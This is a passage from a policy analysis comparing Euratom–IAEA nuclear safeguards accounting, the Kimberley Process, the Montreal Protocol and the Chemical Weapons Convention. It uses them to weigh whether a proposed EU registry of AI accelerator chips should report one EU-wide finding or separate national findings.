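| Euratom Community | Central accounts; the area inside which the IAEA makes no special inspection of transfers | Preamble, Articles 71, 93 and 96, Protocol |

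Under Article 30, the IAEA's technical conclusion states, for each material balance area, how much material is unaccounted for over a period and how accurate that figure is. This is much narrower than the preamble's reference to "nuclear materials accounting for the Community as a whole". If a site's unaccounted difference is −35 g and the limits of accuracy are 50 g either way, measurement error could explain the difference. The conclusion for a Spanish power station would describe only that site and would not judge Spain.

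The agreement deals with states individually when something has gone wrong. Under Article 18, the IAEA's Board of Governors, made up of some of its member governments, may call on either the Community or one state to take urgent action. If the Board finds that the IAEA cannot verify that nobody has diverted material to weapons, Article 19 allows it to report the matter under the IAEA's statute, which can take it to the UN Security Council. The Board must first give the Community or the state a chance to reassure it, "in so far as either Party is individually concerned". The agreement has no rule for deciding which party is concerned if a consignment vanishes between two states.

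The exemption quota works differently again. At the Community's request, the IAEA must release small quantities of material from safeguards, but Article 37 sets one limit for all the states combined. For plutonium and enriched uranium together, the limit is one kilogram after weighting. Plutonium counts at its full weight, and uranium enriched to less than 20% counts at its weight multiplied by five times the square of its enrichment. For uranium enriched to 4%, the factor is:

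5 × 0.04² = 0.008

The whole quota is therefore 1 / 0.008 = 125 kg of such uranium, a quarter of the amount in one of the German factory's fuel assemblies. If Belgium had already exempted 100 kg, Austria could get no more than 25 kg. Under the IAEA's model agreement for single countries, each of the 26 would have had its own quota.

### Spain, France and everywhere else

Article 98 defines "States" as the members without nuclear weapons and "Community" as all the territory where the Euratom Treaty applies. The Community must notify the IAEA of any transfer out of the States that exceeds one effective kilogram, and the 40 assemblies amount to 32. The notice gives the dates, the destination and the point at which the receiving state takes responsibility. The IAEA may then make what the agreement calls an ad hoc inspection of the fuel before it leaves, but may not delay the shipment. Articles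 71, 93 and 96 exclude transfers within the Community from these inspections.

Read together, the articles produce three cases:

| Destination of the German fuel | Advance notice to the IAEA | Ad hoc inspection because of the transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Spain | No | No |
| France | Yes | No |
| A country outside Euratom | Yes | Yes |

Fuel shipped to France is an unusual case because it leaves the group of 26 but stays inside the Community. The IAEA gets a warning, but the inspection that would normally follow does not take place. INFCIRC/193 counts only shipments within the States as domestic, so the fuel for France is an export. Under Euratom's own rules, the factory still reports it with the domestic code SD. The Commission presumably reclassifies such entries before passing them to the IAEA.

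The exclusion covers only inspections that a transfer would trigger. IAEA inspectors can still check the same fuel during routine inspections of the German factory and the Spanish power station.

### How the IAEA can match a shipment between two states

The agreement does not set out a separate procedure for pairing a shipment from one state with its receipt in another. It requires records that make pairing possible, and most of them reach the IAEA through the Commission:

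1. Under the Protocol attached to the agreement, the Commission collects the operators' reports, keeps central accounts and checks the data.
2. Each month it sends the IAEA inventory change reports for every area. A shipment line identifies the batch and, as appropriate, the sending and receiving areas.
3. Twice a year the IAEA sends the Commission a statement of the book inventory it has calculated for each area.
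4. After a physical count, the Commission sends a balance report that lists shipper/receiver differences separately from the unaccounted difference.
5. On routine inspections, the IAEA's staff can look into the possible causes of both.

The IAEA therefore receives the sender's and receiver's reports on a German–Spanish shipment from the same office and in the same format. It can match them by batch and area code, just as it would for a shipment from Hamburg to Munich. Under Article 81, one criterion for deciding how much to inspect is how easily information from different areas can be correlated.

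The weakness of this arrangement is the IAEA's dependence on the Commission's work. If the Commission persuaded two operators to correct a mismatch before it sent the monthly report, the IAEA might never learn about it. Article 3 is meant to limit this dependence by requiring the IAEA to make independent measurements and observations. The Protocol softens that requirement by having IAEA inspectors observe the Commission's inspections, instead of repeating them, wherever this achieves their purpose.

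The two bodies went further in 1992 with a "New Partnership Approach", under which they share laboratories and one inspector does each job. Sudakovova quotes a former head of the Commission's safeguards directorate, who said the approach brought significant savings while each side still reached its own conclusions. He was describing his own organisation's system, so his claim about savings is more persuasive than his claim about independence.

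There is also a gap in responsibility for transfers within the group. For material entering or leaving the group, Article 91 requires the two sides to agree on the point at which responsibility passes, which can be no later than the arrival of the goods. No such rule applies between Germany and Spain. Article 97, which requires a special report if material seems to be lost or significantly delayed during a transfer, also covers only movements into or out of the group. A loss between the two countries would come under Article 68's general duty to report losses, which, like Euratom's own general rule, does not mention delay. The gap hardly affects the IAEA's accounts, because each area's books record what left and what arrived, but it would be a problem for anyone deciding whether missing fuel counted against Germany or Spain.

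### What the IAEA publishes

Article 6 allows the IAEA to publish only summarised information on nuclear material, and only if the Board decides to and the states concerned or the Community agree. The balances for each area stay confidential. Every year the IAEA instead publishes one statement for the previous calendar year, in which the wording of a country's conclusion depends mainly on its type of agreement. Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, reported these results for 2024:

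| Type of agreement | States | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive agreement and additional protocol | 75 | All nuclear material remained in peaceful activities |
| Comprehensive agreement and additional protocol | 61 | Declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities |
| Comprehensive agreement only | 31 | Declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities |
| Comprehensive agreement with an outdated protocol for small quantities | 15 | None |
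| Voluntary agreement of a nuclear-weapon state | 5 | Material under safeguards in selected facilities remained in peaceful activities, or the state withdrew it as the agreement allows |
| Agreement covering particular items only | 3 | Those items remained in peaceful activities |

A comprehensive agreement, such as INFCIRC/193, covers all of a country's peaceful nuclear material. An additional protocol gives inspectors more information and access to more places, so the IAEA can look for material that a government has not declared. From the accounts alone, it can only tell whether declared material is still where it should be. The IAEA draws the broader conclusion, the first in the table, when it finds no sign of diversion or of undeclared material or activities. It drew this conclusion for Morocco for the first time in 2024. According to a statement by the EU (2026) to the Board in June,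 75 states had the broader conclusion for 2025 and 63 were still under evaluation.

The IAEA draws none of these conclusions for the EU or Euratom as a unit. The 26 members other than France share a safeguards agreement, but the IAEA counts each of them separately. A single finding for all 27 members would also be difficult to word, because France is one of the five nuclear-weapon states. The Commission accounts for all French civil nuclear material, but the IAEA's conclusion covers only material in facilities the IAEA has selected. The IAEA selected ten facilities across the five states in 2024, according to a table by Japan's atomic energy agency, the JAEA.

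Cyprus may have been another exception, as one of the 15 states for which the IAEA drew no conclusion for 2024. The small quantities protocol reduces inspections in countries with little or no nuclear material. Its original version suspended so many duties that the IAEA no longer draws any conclusion for countries where it still applies. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) lists Cyprus among the countries that amended such a protocol between July 2024 and June 2025. Nuclear Engineering International's list of amendments in 2024 does not include it, so Cyprus probably made the change in early 2025.

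Cyprus, Zambia and Saint Vincent and the Grenadines all appear to have amended their protocols in the first half of 2025, yet the number of states with the old text fell only from 15 to 13. Cyprus may not have been among the 15, because its protocol may have belonged to an earlier national agreement, which Article 23 suspends when a country joins INFCIRC/193. If Cyprus was among them, two countries under the same agreement, with the Commission keeping accounts for both, had different results in the same year.

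### From inspecting plants to assessing states

In 1973 the size and type of a plant largely determined how often inspectors came. Article 80 sets a yearly ceiling for each one. For a reactor it is a sixth of an inspector's year of 300 days, or 50 days. For a plant that makes low-enriched fuel it is 100 days plus 0.4 days for every effective kilogram it holds or handles in a year, whichever is greater. If the German factory handled 500 tonnes of uranium enriched to 4%, it would handle 500,000 × 0.0016 = 800 effective kilograms, and the ceiling would be:

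100 + 0.4 × 800 = 420 days

The same factory in Spain would have the same inspection ceiling. The country affects only the actual number of inspections, through the criteria in Article 81. One criterion is how far a state's nuclear activities depend on those of other states.

*The Changing Landscape of Non-proliferation and the EU* (Södersten 2019), a study for the Swedish nuclear regulator, traces how this changed. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme before the 1991 Gulf War despite having a comprehensive agreement, mainly using undeclared material at undeclared sites. The IAEA responded with the additional protocol in 1997. It then introduced integrated safeguards, which combine the old and new measures for each country. These usually mean fewer routine inspections in return for some at very short notice. Only states with the broader conclusion qualify. According to the JAEA, 71 of the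 75 had integrated safeguards in 2024.

The IAEA negotiated integrated safeguards for the EU with the European Commission. Its *Agreement Reached on Integrated Safeguards in European Union* (2010) announced arrangements for all the EU's non-nuclear-weapon states with significant nuclear activities. To qualify, those states must already have had the broader conclusion. The head of IAEA safeguards at the time gave a reason that applied to each state individually: once the IAEA was confident that a state's activities were purely peaceful, it could adapt its inspections to that state.

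The present method, the state-level approach, starts with the country and works down to the plants. IAEA staff apply it in roughly these steps:

1. They identify the routes by which the state could obtain material for a weapon, through its declared plants, secret ones or both.
2. They estimate how long each route would take. Two years or less counts as near term, two to five years as medium term, and anything longer as long term.
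3. They set a higher detection goal for short routes, and for those that use sensitive material such as separated plutonium.
4. They turn the goals into targets for each step along a route, then choose the inspections and other checks that would meet them.

By mid-2025 the IAEA had prepared or updated such plans for 45 states using a recently refined version of the method. It found that the expected number of field visits stayed the same or fell for almost all of them. It has not yet decided whether to use the refined version in the nuclear-weapon states, so France is a separate case here too.

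Whether the IAEA assesses member states separately or together affects the result. Suppose one member state has an enrichment plant and its neighbour has only reactors. Assessed separately, the neighbour has longer routes to a weapon, because it would first have to build an enrichment or reprocessing plant. If the IAEA assessed the two as one state, the shortest route would presumably set the standard for both, and inspectors might visit the neighbour's reactors more often. However, a state-by-state assessment could overlook help from across an open border, unless staff give weight to the interdependence that Article 81 mentions.

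The EU's common system does enter each assessment. Södersten lists the six factors that the IAEA considers for a state:

- its type of agreement and the conclusion the IAEA has drawn;
- its nuclear industry and technical capabilities;
- the technical capability of its national or regional accounting system;
- the IAEA's ability to carry out particular measures there;
- the state's cooperation with the IAEA;
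- the IAEA's past experience in the country.

For every EU member, the third factor is Euratom's accounts, so it should seldom distinguish one member from another. The fifth may vary more. EU law does not require a national safeguards authority, and Södersten found that Sweden and Finland had kept theirs while Germany and Spain had no separate authority. She studied only these four countries and calls her findings descriptive, but they still show that the same Euratom rules can operate alongside quite different national arrangements.

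### The positions of the Commission and the member states

There appears to be little public record of a dispute over whether the IAEA should treat the EU as one unit in the state-level approach. The clearest demand for group treatment is much older than that approach. According to the preamble of INFCIRC/193, the Community's members said when they signed the NPT that any agreement would have to leave their rights and obligations, and those of the Community, unaffected. Under the resulting agreement, the IAEA verifies the findings of the Community's system, must "make full use" of it, and deals with the Commission on reports. The Commission can also ask for consultations if it thinks the IAEA is concentrating inspections too heavily on particular plants.

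Since 2010, public statements by the EU and the Commission have supported assessing each state separately. That year the Commission welcomed the integrated safeguards agreement as a sign of the importance that the EU, its member states and the IAEA attached to non-proliferation. The Commission and eight member states, including France and Germany, later lent experts to help the IAEA standardise its estimates of how long a secret programme would take. In June 2026 the EU told the Board that it supported the state-level concept and looked forward to more information about it. In the same statement, the EU gave the number of states with the broader conclusion and did not ask for a collective finding.

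Södersten notes that some other IAEA members have opposed the concept, and she sees the challenge as differentiating between states without discriminating. The IAEA maintains that its method meets this challenge because its goals depend on each state's technical capabilities, type of agreement and safeguards conclusion. EU governments have less reason to object, because most of them probably gained from the concept through fewer inspections. *ESARDA Contributions to IAEA's State Level Concept*, a paper by European safeguards researchers, describes the change as a move from a "bottom-up" method to a "top-down" one. It also points out that the IAEA had always considered the state as a whole when evaluating its results, so the change may have been smaller than the new terms suggest.

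### Britain's change of status

Britain joined Euratom in 1973 and left on 31 January 2020, according to the Council of the EU. The change in the accounts came on 31 December 2020, at the end of the transition period, when the reporting rules in *The Nuclear Safeguards (EU Exit) Regulations 2019* (2019) took effect. These rules reserve the codes SD and RD for movements within the United Kingdom. A shipment of fuel from the German factory to a British power station takes the same route as before, but both ends of the record have changed:

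| | Until the end of 2020 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| German factory's code | SD (domestic shipment) | SF (export) |
| British power station's code | RD (domestic receipt) | RF (import) |
| Office that receives the British report | European Commission | Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) |
| Sender in the British record | Factory's area code | Country code, or area code if known, with name and address |
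| Duty to repeat the factory's batch name | Very probably yes | No |

The last line matters most for matching records. The British rules copied the duty to repeat the shipper's batch name, which supports the view that it was already part of Euratom's practice by 2019, but they apply it only to domestic receipts. The power station may now give the imported assemblies its own names, and an official matching the records may have to rely on dates, weights and addresses. The Commission also has only the German record, and the ONR only the British one.

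The IAEA can still connect the two, because Article 12 requires it to keep a record of each transfer out of the States. Under a weapon state's voluntary agreement, the fuel may not be under IAEA safeguards in Britain. In that case, the Community must arrange for Britain to confirm the transfer within three months of taking responsibility for the fuel. Under Euratom's monthly reporting, the Commission would have been told of the fuel's receipt within about six weeks of its departure.

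Brexit changed less for the IAEA than for Euratom. As a nuclear-weapon state, Britain was never one of the "States" in INFCIRC/193, so a German shipment there already required notice to the IAEA. Because Britain has left the Community, the IAEA may now also make an ad hoc inspection before the fuel leaves Germany. The IAEA's 2024 conclusion for Britain had the same wording as the one for France, which stayed in Euratom. A Euratom-wide total would have shown a sudden rise in exports at the start of 2021, even if the shipments themselves had not changed.

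Britain had to replace what Euratom had done for it since 1973. A year before the departure, Sudakovova wrote that this would require a new computer system to track nuclear material, more inspectors at the Office for Nuclear Regulation, a new agreement with the IAEA and new cooperation agreements with supplier countries. The government planned to run the new system alongside Euratom's before taking over. The 2018 draft withdrawal agreement required safeguards as effective and extensive as Euratom's. Under it, Britain would take ownership of Euratom's equipment in the country and reimburse the EU for it.

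The British reporting form closely resembles Euratom's, down to most of its codes, and the copying left errors in the notes. The notes place the report and line numbers that identify a corrected entry in fields 38 and 39, but on the form they are fields 36 and 37. Field 38 is for comments, and field 39 is for the burn-up of reactor fuel. Other field references in the notes are also off by two, so the drafters probably deleted two fields from a longer form and kept the old numbering. Operators can no doubt work around this, but a program that followed the notes literally would put the numbers in the wrong fields.

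A non-weapon state that left Euratom would face a harder break, because it would also leave the group that INFCIRC/193 covers. The agreement has a procedure for joining but none for leaving, and it defines its "States" as members of the Community. Sweden and Finland had their own agreements with the IAEA before they joined the Community, and these might come back into force, since Article 23 only suspends them. Belgium, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg and the Netherlands had no individual NPT agreements before the common one, so each would presumably have to negotiate a new one.

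## One finding for the EU or one for each member state

The IAEA draws a separate conclusion for each member state, even though Euratom keeps one set of accounts for all of them. A chip registry's operator would also have to choose between one finding for the EU and 27 national ones. The choice matters because the same records can balance at one level but not the other.

### Why the two levels can disagree

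Trade between member states counts in each state's book inventory but not in the EU's, because the chips were in the EU before the move and should still be there afterwards.

Each recorded shipment to another member state lowers the sender's book inventory, and each recorded receipt raises the receiver's. If S is the total of all recorded intra-EU shipments and R the total of all recorded intra-EU receipts, the 27 national books add up to:

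sum of national book inventories = EU book inventory − S + R

The physical total is the same however officials group the sites. If U is the unaccounted difference, it follows that:

U(EU) = sum of U(state) − (S − R)

The national differences add up to the EU difference when shipments between member states equal receipts. Otherwise, no national result includes the gap between shipments and receipts.

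The first case is a lost server, as in the earlier example of 1,000 accelerators sent from Ireland to Poland. State A holds 10,000 chips and ships 1,000. State B holds 5,000 and receives 992.

| Case 1: the lost server | State A | State B | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | 10,000 | 5,000 | 15,000 |
| Recorded transfers | −1,000 | +992 | not counted |
| Book inventory | 9,000 | 5,992 | 15,000 |
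| Physical inventory | 9,000 | 5,992 | 14,992 |
| Unaccounted difference | 0 | 0 | −8 |

Both national books balance, but the EU is eight chips short. The formula gives the same result: 0 − (1,000 − 992) = −8.

In the second case, a company in B falsely confirms that it received all 1,000 chips, which actually went to a registered site in state C. Suppose C already had 3,000 chips.

| Case 2: the false confirmation | State A | State B | State C | EU |
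|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | 10,000 | 5,000 | 3,000 | 18,000 |
| Recorded transfers | −1,000 | +1,000 | 0 | not counted |
| Book inventory | 9,000 | 6,000 | 3,000 | 18,000 |
| Physical inventory | 9,000 | 5,000 | 4,000 | 18,000 |
| Unaccounted difference | 0 | −1,000 | +1,000 | 0 |

The EU total balances because the surplus in C cancels the shortage in B. The total is the right answer for a supplier that only wants to know whether chips have left the EU, but it would badly mislead one that limits how many chips C may have, as the AI Diffusion Rule would have done for 17 member states.

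The false confirmation shows up this way only if inspectors find the extra chips in C. If the operator there hid them during the count, C would balance, while B and the EU would each be 1,000 short. Inspectors would then find a shortfall at both levels, but the national result would place the loss in B even though the chips were in C.

National totals can hide faults in the same way. If the company that lied and the site that got the chips were both in Poland, the Polish total would be zero. The formula also works for individual sites, with domestic transfers in place of intra-EU ones.

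The date of the count also matters at the EU level. If every site counted its stock on 2 March, while the 1,000 chips were on the road, the EU would appear to be 1,000 short. The registry could use the senders' notices to list them as in transit, but its staff could not tell a late consignment from a lost one until the deadline for the receipt passed.

### Rough diamonds: the EU as one participant

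The Kimberley Process, an international scheme in operation since 2003, aims to keep diamonds mined by rebel groups out of legal trade. Participants may trade rough (uncut) diamonds only with one another. Each parcel travels in a tamper-resistant container with a government certificate, and the importing authority confirms its arrival to the exporting authority. Participants also publish figures on production and trade.

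The EU is a single participant in the Kimberley Process, represented by the European Commission. When rough diamonds are imported, one of a few designated authorities in the member states, the best known of which is in Antwerp, must check the parcel and its certificate. After that, the stones can move between member states without another certificate, so the trail inside the EU consists largely of company invoices and warranties. An exporter needs a new EU certificate and has to show that the stones entered the EU lawfully.

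Under this arrangement, a dealer could send rough diamonds from Antwerp to London as an internal movement until the end of 2020. Britain has since been a separate participant, so the same parcel now needs a certificate and appears in both sides' statistics.

Other participants in the Kimberley Process would hold the EU responsible for a failure, even if one office in one member state was at fault. However, each member state sets its own penalties for traders under the 2002 EU regulation that introduced the scheme. The Kimberley Process can exclude a participant, and it removed the Republic of Congo in 2004 because the country could not account for the origin of the diamonds it exported. Excluding the EU would stop lawful rough-diamond trade in all 27 member states. That prospect would give them a strong interest in one another's controls, but it also makes exclusion hard to use.

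The Kimberley Process is weak evidence that one EU finding would work for chips, because its figures do not include a physical count of stocks. They can show that a participant exported more than it mined or imported, but not that eight stones disappeared between two European dealers. Rough diamonds also leave the scheme legitimately when cutters polish them.

### Ozone-depleting gases: a shared limit

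The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits gases that damage the ozone layer. Its parties include the EU and every member state. It belongs to the Vienna Convention, which defines a "regional economic integration organization" as a body of sovereign states with competence (legal authority) over the matters the treaty governs (Czech Ministry of the Environment, 2025).

Article 2(8), as copied on the legal database PacLII, allows member states of such an organisation to agree to meet their consumption limits jointly, provided their combined consumption stays within the combined limit. All the member states and the organisation must be parties to the treaty, and they must tell its secretariat how they will carry out the agreement.

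The Protocol defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports, so trade between member states cancels out in the EU total, as it does in the chip formula. Suppose Germany produces 100 tonnes of a gas and sends 60 to Spain, with no other production or trade. Germany then consumes 40 tonnes and Spain 60. If Germany's limit were 60 tonnes and Spain's 50, Spain would exceed its own limit by 10 tonnes, but neither country would break the rules under joint fulfilment, because their combined consumption of 100 tonnes is below their combined limit of 110.

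As with the false confirmation, the total hides a surplus in one country. But the parties to the Protocol chose that result because a tonne of gas does the same damage to the ozone layer wherever it is released. Governments could treat chips the same way only if they agreed that a chip's location within the EU did not matter.

Joint fulfilment covers consumption but not production. Production limits still apply to individual states. A state may transfer part of its allowance to another party but must notify the secretariat by the time the transfer takes effect. A chip agreement could similarly set a shared EU limit on chips in use and separate national rules for chip factories.

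It is less clear who is responsible for a breach. Article 2(8) does not divide the blame if the joint total is too high. The Vienna Convention lets the organisation and its members decide their respective responsibilities, which helps other parties only if the EU tells them what was decided. The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases was more precise. If a group like the EU missed its joint target, each member state was responsible, together with the organisation, for its own notified share. A joint finding on chips would need a similar clause, because without one governments could argue for a long time about who had to explain the missing chips.

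The Montreal Protocol now covers hydrofluorocarbons, a group of refrigerant gases. To keep the EU within its limit, the Commission gives import quotas directly to companies and does not need national quotas. National authorities still investigate smuggling and impose penalties, so even this highly centralised system depends on inspectors in all 27 member states.

### Chemicals: each state declares its own trade

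Only states are parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has been in force since 1997. Its inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, monitors trade in chemicals that have both lawful uses and uses in weapons. The convention divides these chemicals into three schedules, with the most dangerous in Schedule 1.

Each government adds up its imports and exports of each Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 chemical for the year, by partner country, and declares the totals. OPCW staff then compare the exporter's figure with the importer's. They count a gap as a discrepancy only if it exceeds a threshold, which is 30 tonnes for a Schedule 3 chemical and between 1 kilogram and 1 tonne for a Schedule 2 chemical.

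Importing and exporting states' declarations of chemical transfers disagree most of the time. OPCW (2025) counted 1,613 transfers for 2023, of which 807 were above the declaration threshold. Of those 807, 567 (70%) had discrepancies, involving 89 countries. The Stimson Center's *Transfer Discrepancies in CWC Scheduled Chemicals Trade Flows* (2022) gives 581 out of 817 (71%) for 2019. The OPCW issued new guidance and a standard reply form between those years, but they had made no visible difference by 2023.

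A government with a discrepancy has not necessarily lost any chemicals. The OPCW's *Guidance for Completing the Transfer Discrepancies Reply Form* (2022) lists the main causes:

- typing errors, such as declaring litres as kilograms, or reading 1,500 as one and a half;
- naming the wrong chemical, or counting the whole weight of a mixture;
- a shipment that leaves in December and arrives in January;
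- different national thresholds for what companies must report;
- a missing declaration;
- confusion over transit countries and free ports.

In the guidance's example of how thresholds affect declarations, the exporting state counts mixtures containing more than 10% of a chemical, while the importing state counts only those above 30%. The exporter declares 25.8 tonnes and the importer 21, a gap of 4.8 tonnes although nothing is missing. Member states that disagreed about which accelerators to register would produce the same kind of gap.

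Even if two states use the same threshold, their totals can differ when each company applies it separately. In another example, both states ask companies to report a chemical only if the amount is at least one tonne. The exporting state declares 1.2 tonnes, because its smaller sellers are each below the limit, while the importing state declares 2.6. A registry that required sellers to report every sale, however small, would avoid this.

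The OPCW's list does not include the lack of customs borders inside the EU, but this could still contribute to discrepancies. A training official told a course for eastern European customs officers that customs were "the main, and often sole, source of information" on this trade, according to OPCW (2016). A shipment from Germany to Spain creates no customs declaration, so both governments must get the figures from companies. The shipment presumably still counts as an import, because a 2008 OPCW decision defines an import as a physical movement from one state's territory to another's. A WTO guide says the decision was meant to reduce discrepancies by making states report in the same way.

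European officials know about transfer discrepancies, which were a main topic at a 2016 meeting of the chemical industry, the OPCW, the World Customs Organisation and the European Commission, according to Chimica Oggi-Chemistry Today's *Cefic steps up cooperation against chemicals weapons discrepancies* (2016). The published totals do not separate pairs of EU states from other pairs, so the link between discrepancies and the lack of customs records inside the EU is only a reasonable guess. A higher discrepancy rate between EU states than between other pairs would be good evidence for it.

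The OPCW's *Declarations Handbook 2013* (2022) gives an example that resembles the false confirmation. State X declares that it exported 60 tonnes to state Y, and state Z declares that it imported 60 tonnes from Y, but Y declares nothing. A trader has probably sent the goods through a port or free zone in Y without officials there recording them. One consignment produces two discrepancies, so the 567 cases may come from fewer mistakes. A shipment over the new year can also produce two, one in each year.

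Each government is responsible for its own declaration, and the OPCW writes separately to both governments when their figures differ. The handbook advises them to recheck their records, check with their companies and then contact each other. Secrecy rules can prevent direct contact, so the OPCW can pass confidential messages between them. If both governments confirm their figures, they can mark the cause as unidentified on the reply form, and the figures may never agree.

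Schedule 1 has a much better record. Both governments must notify each transfer in advance, and their records matched for 28 of the 29 transfers declared for 2023. Schedule 1 transfers are few and very closely controlled, so the comparison is not entirely fair, but it suggests that matching individual shipments works better than comparing annual totals. With 70% of the totals in dispute, a real diversion would be hard to tell from a clerical error.

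The three regimes divide responsibility in different ways:

| Regime | Figure for the EU or for each state | Moves between member states | Who answers for a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimberley Process | One for the EU | No certificate | The EU towards other participants; traders under national penalties |
| Montreal Protocol, joint fulfilment | One consumption total; production by state | Cancel out of the total | The EU and its members, which decide the division between them |
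| Chemical Weapons Convention | One for each state | Each side presumably declares them | Each state for its own declarations |

### The case for one EU finding

Under single market rules, an accelerator can move from Rotterdam to Warsaw as freely as from Rotterdam to Utrecht. A finding for Poland would require counting the chips that cross its national border, although neither customs nor the companies need a count there. Each operator already knows what is on its site, but a national figure also requires reliable reports of every move across the border.

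An EU total needs less information than national totals, because officials could calculate it from stock counts, imports, exports and scrapping, without reports of moves inside the EU. If companies made 2,000 cross-border transfers a year and had to report each one at both ends, they would avoid filing 4,000 reports. But if the result were −8, officials would have no indication of where in the EU the server was lost. Transfer reports are mainly useful for narrowing that search, so a registry would probably want them whether it published one finding for the EU or one for each member state.

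A single finding would also avoid ranking the member states. A supplier country could use a poor result for Greece or Portugal to justify a stricter limit there, and buyers might move their orders to a state with a cleaner record. But the United States divided the EU into two groups in January 2025 without national findings. A good national record might even help a government in the less favoured group, which could then offer evidence as well as assurances.

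Some national figures would also reveal company secrets. If one company ran the only large data centre in a small member state, the published total would be close to that company's stock. Statistical offices usually withhold a figure when too few companies contribute to it. A registry could do the same, but this would leave gaps in the national findings for member states where one operator held most of the chips.

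The EU already represents its members in some treaties on hazardous goods. The preamble of its regulation on the Rotterdam Convention, which covers trade in dangerous chemicals, makes the Commission the single contact point for the treaty's secretariat, according to the copy on Lexploria. A chip agreement with the United States or China could use the same arrangement, which would give the other side one office to ask about a missing consignment.

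### The case for national findings

A treaty on AI would probably bind member states, because national security remains a national responsibility under EU law. The EU controls trade policy, so it would probably be a party too. Nuclear safeguards agreements took that form, and the IAEA still draws a separate conclusion for each state. A foreign government that feared a secret computing project would want to know which government had promised not to run one.

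Enforcement is national too. Police search warehouses, export-control authorities refuse licences and prosecutors bring charges, all under the law of one member state. An EU result of −8 doesn't give any of them a case. According to OPCW, 164 of the 193 parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention had reported legislation to implement it by the end of 2024, and only 128 had laws covering all the initial measures. Countries with identical treaty duties put them into law at different speeds, although EU members are not typical of the convention's parties.

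A single external finding for the whole EU would not excuse national governments, because the Commission can take a member state to the Court of Justice for failing to apply EU law. The Court can impose fines if the state ignores the judgment, though these cases often take years. Under the Euratom Treaty the Commission can also act against a company directly. In 1990 it placed a German fuel factory at Lingen under administration for four months after the factory had exported uranium to the United States without declaring it. A chip regulation would need to give the Commission a similar power, which governments might be reluctant to grant.

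The strongest argument for national findings is that a weak state can hide in a large total. Suppose that the EU had one million registered accelerators and that the registry wanted a 95% chance of discovering whether 1% were missing. Using the sampling formula from the discussion of inspections, about 300 random checks would be enough for the EU as a whole. Fewer than two of them would fall on the 6,000 chips in B's books, and the chance of picking at least one of the 1,000 that B does not have would be:

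1 − (1 − 1,000/1,000,000)^300 ≈ 26%

A finding for B alone, to the same 1% standard, would need nearly 300 checks there, which would almost certainly detect some of the missing chips. Findings for all 27 states would need up to 8,100 checks in total, because the 1% standard would apply separately to each state's smaller stock. If the goal were instead to detect a loss of 1,000 chips wherever it occurred, inspectors would have to check about 0.3% of the chips in every state. That would take about 3,000 checks, whether they published one result for the EU or one for each state.

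National findings have the opposite weakness. In the lost-server example, all 27 would be clean even though eight chips were missing. The registry could fix this by keeping chips on the sender's books until the receiver confirms delivery, which is also how long the sender is responsible for them under the transfer protocol outlined earlier. A's book inventory would then be 10,000 − 992 = 9,008, but its physical count would be 9,000, so the eight missing chips would appear as A's shortage.

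With that rule, recorded shipments always equal recorded receipts, and the national differences add up to the EU difference. Chips in transit during a count would need a separate line, or A would appear to have lost chips every time it made a large sale. A might also object to answering for a theft from a depot in another country. Excise law has the same unfairness, since it presumes that missing untaxed brandy disappeared in the state of dispatch unless the sender proves otherwise. The rule would not help with the false confirmation, because the receiver's lie would have moved the chips to B's books.

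### Combining the two levels

The EU index described earlier would hold each chip's serial number and site code, so its staff could calculate every total from the same data and compare the lists behind the totals. After a count, they would see that the 1,000 serial numbers missing in B were the 1,000 unexpected ones in C, and that the confirmation was false. Whether the published finding is for the EU or for a state matters mainly to outsiders, who would not see the lists.

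One way to inform them is to publish an EU finding with an annex. These are the main options, with the results they would give if chips left the sender's books at dispatch:

| What the registry reports | Lost server | False confirmation | Identifies the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU total only | −8 | 0 | No |
| National totals only | 0 in every state | B −1,000; C +1,000 | Only for the false confirmation |
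| EU total with a state annex | −8; every state 0 | 0; B −1,000; C +1,000 | Only for the false confirmation |
| EU total with a confidential site annex | −8; every site 0 | 0; one site −1,000, another +1,000 | To those allowed to see the annex |
| EU total with two extra EU-wide figures | −8; 8 unmatched | 0; differences of 2,000 before cancelling | No |

The state annex reveals both faults but has the political drawbacks of national findings. It would also miss a false confirmation between two sites in the same country, because their errors would cancel out in the national figure.

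A site annex would also expose that. It resembles the IAEA's practice of drawing a confidential technical conclusion for each material balance area, and it would be more useful to inspectors than any national total. However, foreign governments would want to see it, and a list of sites and their stocks is what thieves and competitors would most like to have. If only the Commission and the member states could read it, foreign governments would have to trust them about everything except the EU total.

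The two extra figures would give outsiders more information without naming anyone. One is S − R, the number of chips that senders recorded as shipped and nobody recorded as received. The other adds up the differences at all sites, ignoring plus and minus signs, so that a surplus cannot cancel a shortage. It gives 1,000 + 1,000 = 2,000 for the false confirmation and zero for the lost server. But honest scanning errors also add up. With thousands of sites the total would never be zero, and readers would need several years of figures to recognize an abnormal total.

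The EU has some experience of collecting national evidence while a single representative acts for it externally. Under its regulation on the Rotterdam Convention, member states report to the Commission on customs controls, infringements and penalties, and the Commission combines their answers in a summary (EU Monitor has an example). The summary covers how governments apply the rules and has no stock balance, so a similar report on chips would not reveal the lost server or the false confirmation. It could still accompany a balance, since a lack of fines for false reports might mean that a state's companies are honest or that it has very few inspectors.

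The registry could also publish an EU finding every year and name a member state only when a difference there exceeded a set size and stayed unexplained for, say, 90 days. Under the limit of 16 H100-equivalents discussed earlier, a state would not be named for losing one server of eight H100s, but it would be for losing 1,000 chips. This would spare governments publicity over clerical errors and still put pressure on one that ignored a serious loss.

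It would also give a government a reason to explain a difference away quickly. In the false confirmation, staff could trace the chips to C and correct both books within a week without naming the company in B that had lied about 1,000 accelerators. The annual report would therefore need to include resolved differences and their causes.
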